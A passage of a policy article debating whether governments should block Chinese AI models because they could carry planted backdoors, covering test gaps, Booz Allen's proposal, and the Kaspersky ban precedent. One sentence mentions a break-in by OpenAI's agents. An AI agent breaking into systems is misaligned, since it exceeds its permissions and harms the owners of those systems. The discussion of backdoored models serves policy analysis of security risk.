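That gap in the tests is the best argument for considering a model's origin, including who could have planted a backdoor and which government could order them to. Booz Allen wants the US government to block Chinese models by default, and argues that models which "cannot be proven trustworthy" don't belong in critical software. Taken literally, that rule would exclude American models too. The company's vulnerability scores don't justify a ban on all Chinese models either, since the Chinese Kimi K2.5 had the best score.

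Blocking models by origin also has a security drawback. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, but points out that a ban would have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

The two approaches can work together. Just Security proposes letting the US government restrict particular developers or uses after testing. It cites the Commerce Department's 2024 ban on antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The department based the ban on Russian law and the software's deep access to users' machines, regardless of how well the product worked. A developer can't overcome that kind of objection by scoring well on a test. The order to remove DeepSeek from federal agencies relies partly on similar reasoning about Chinese law.
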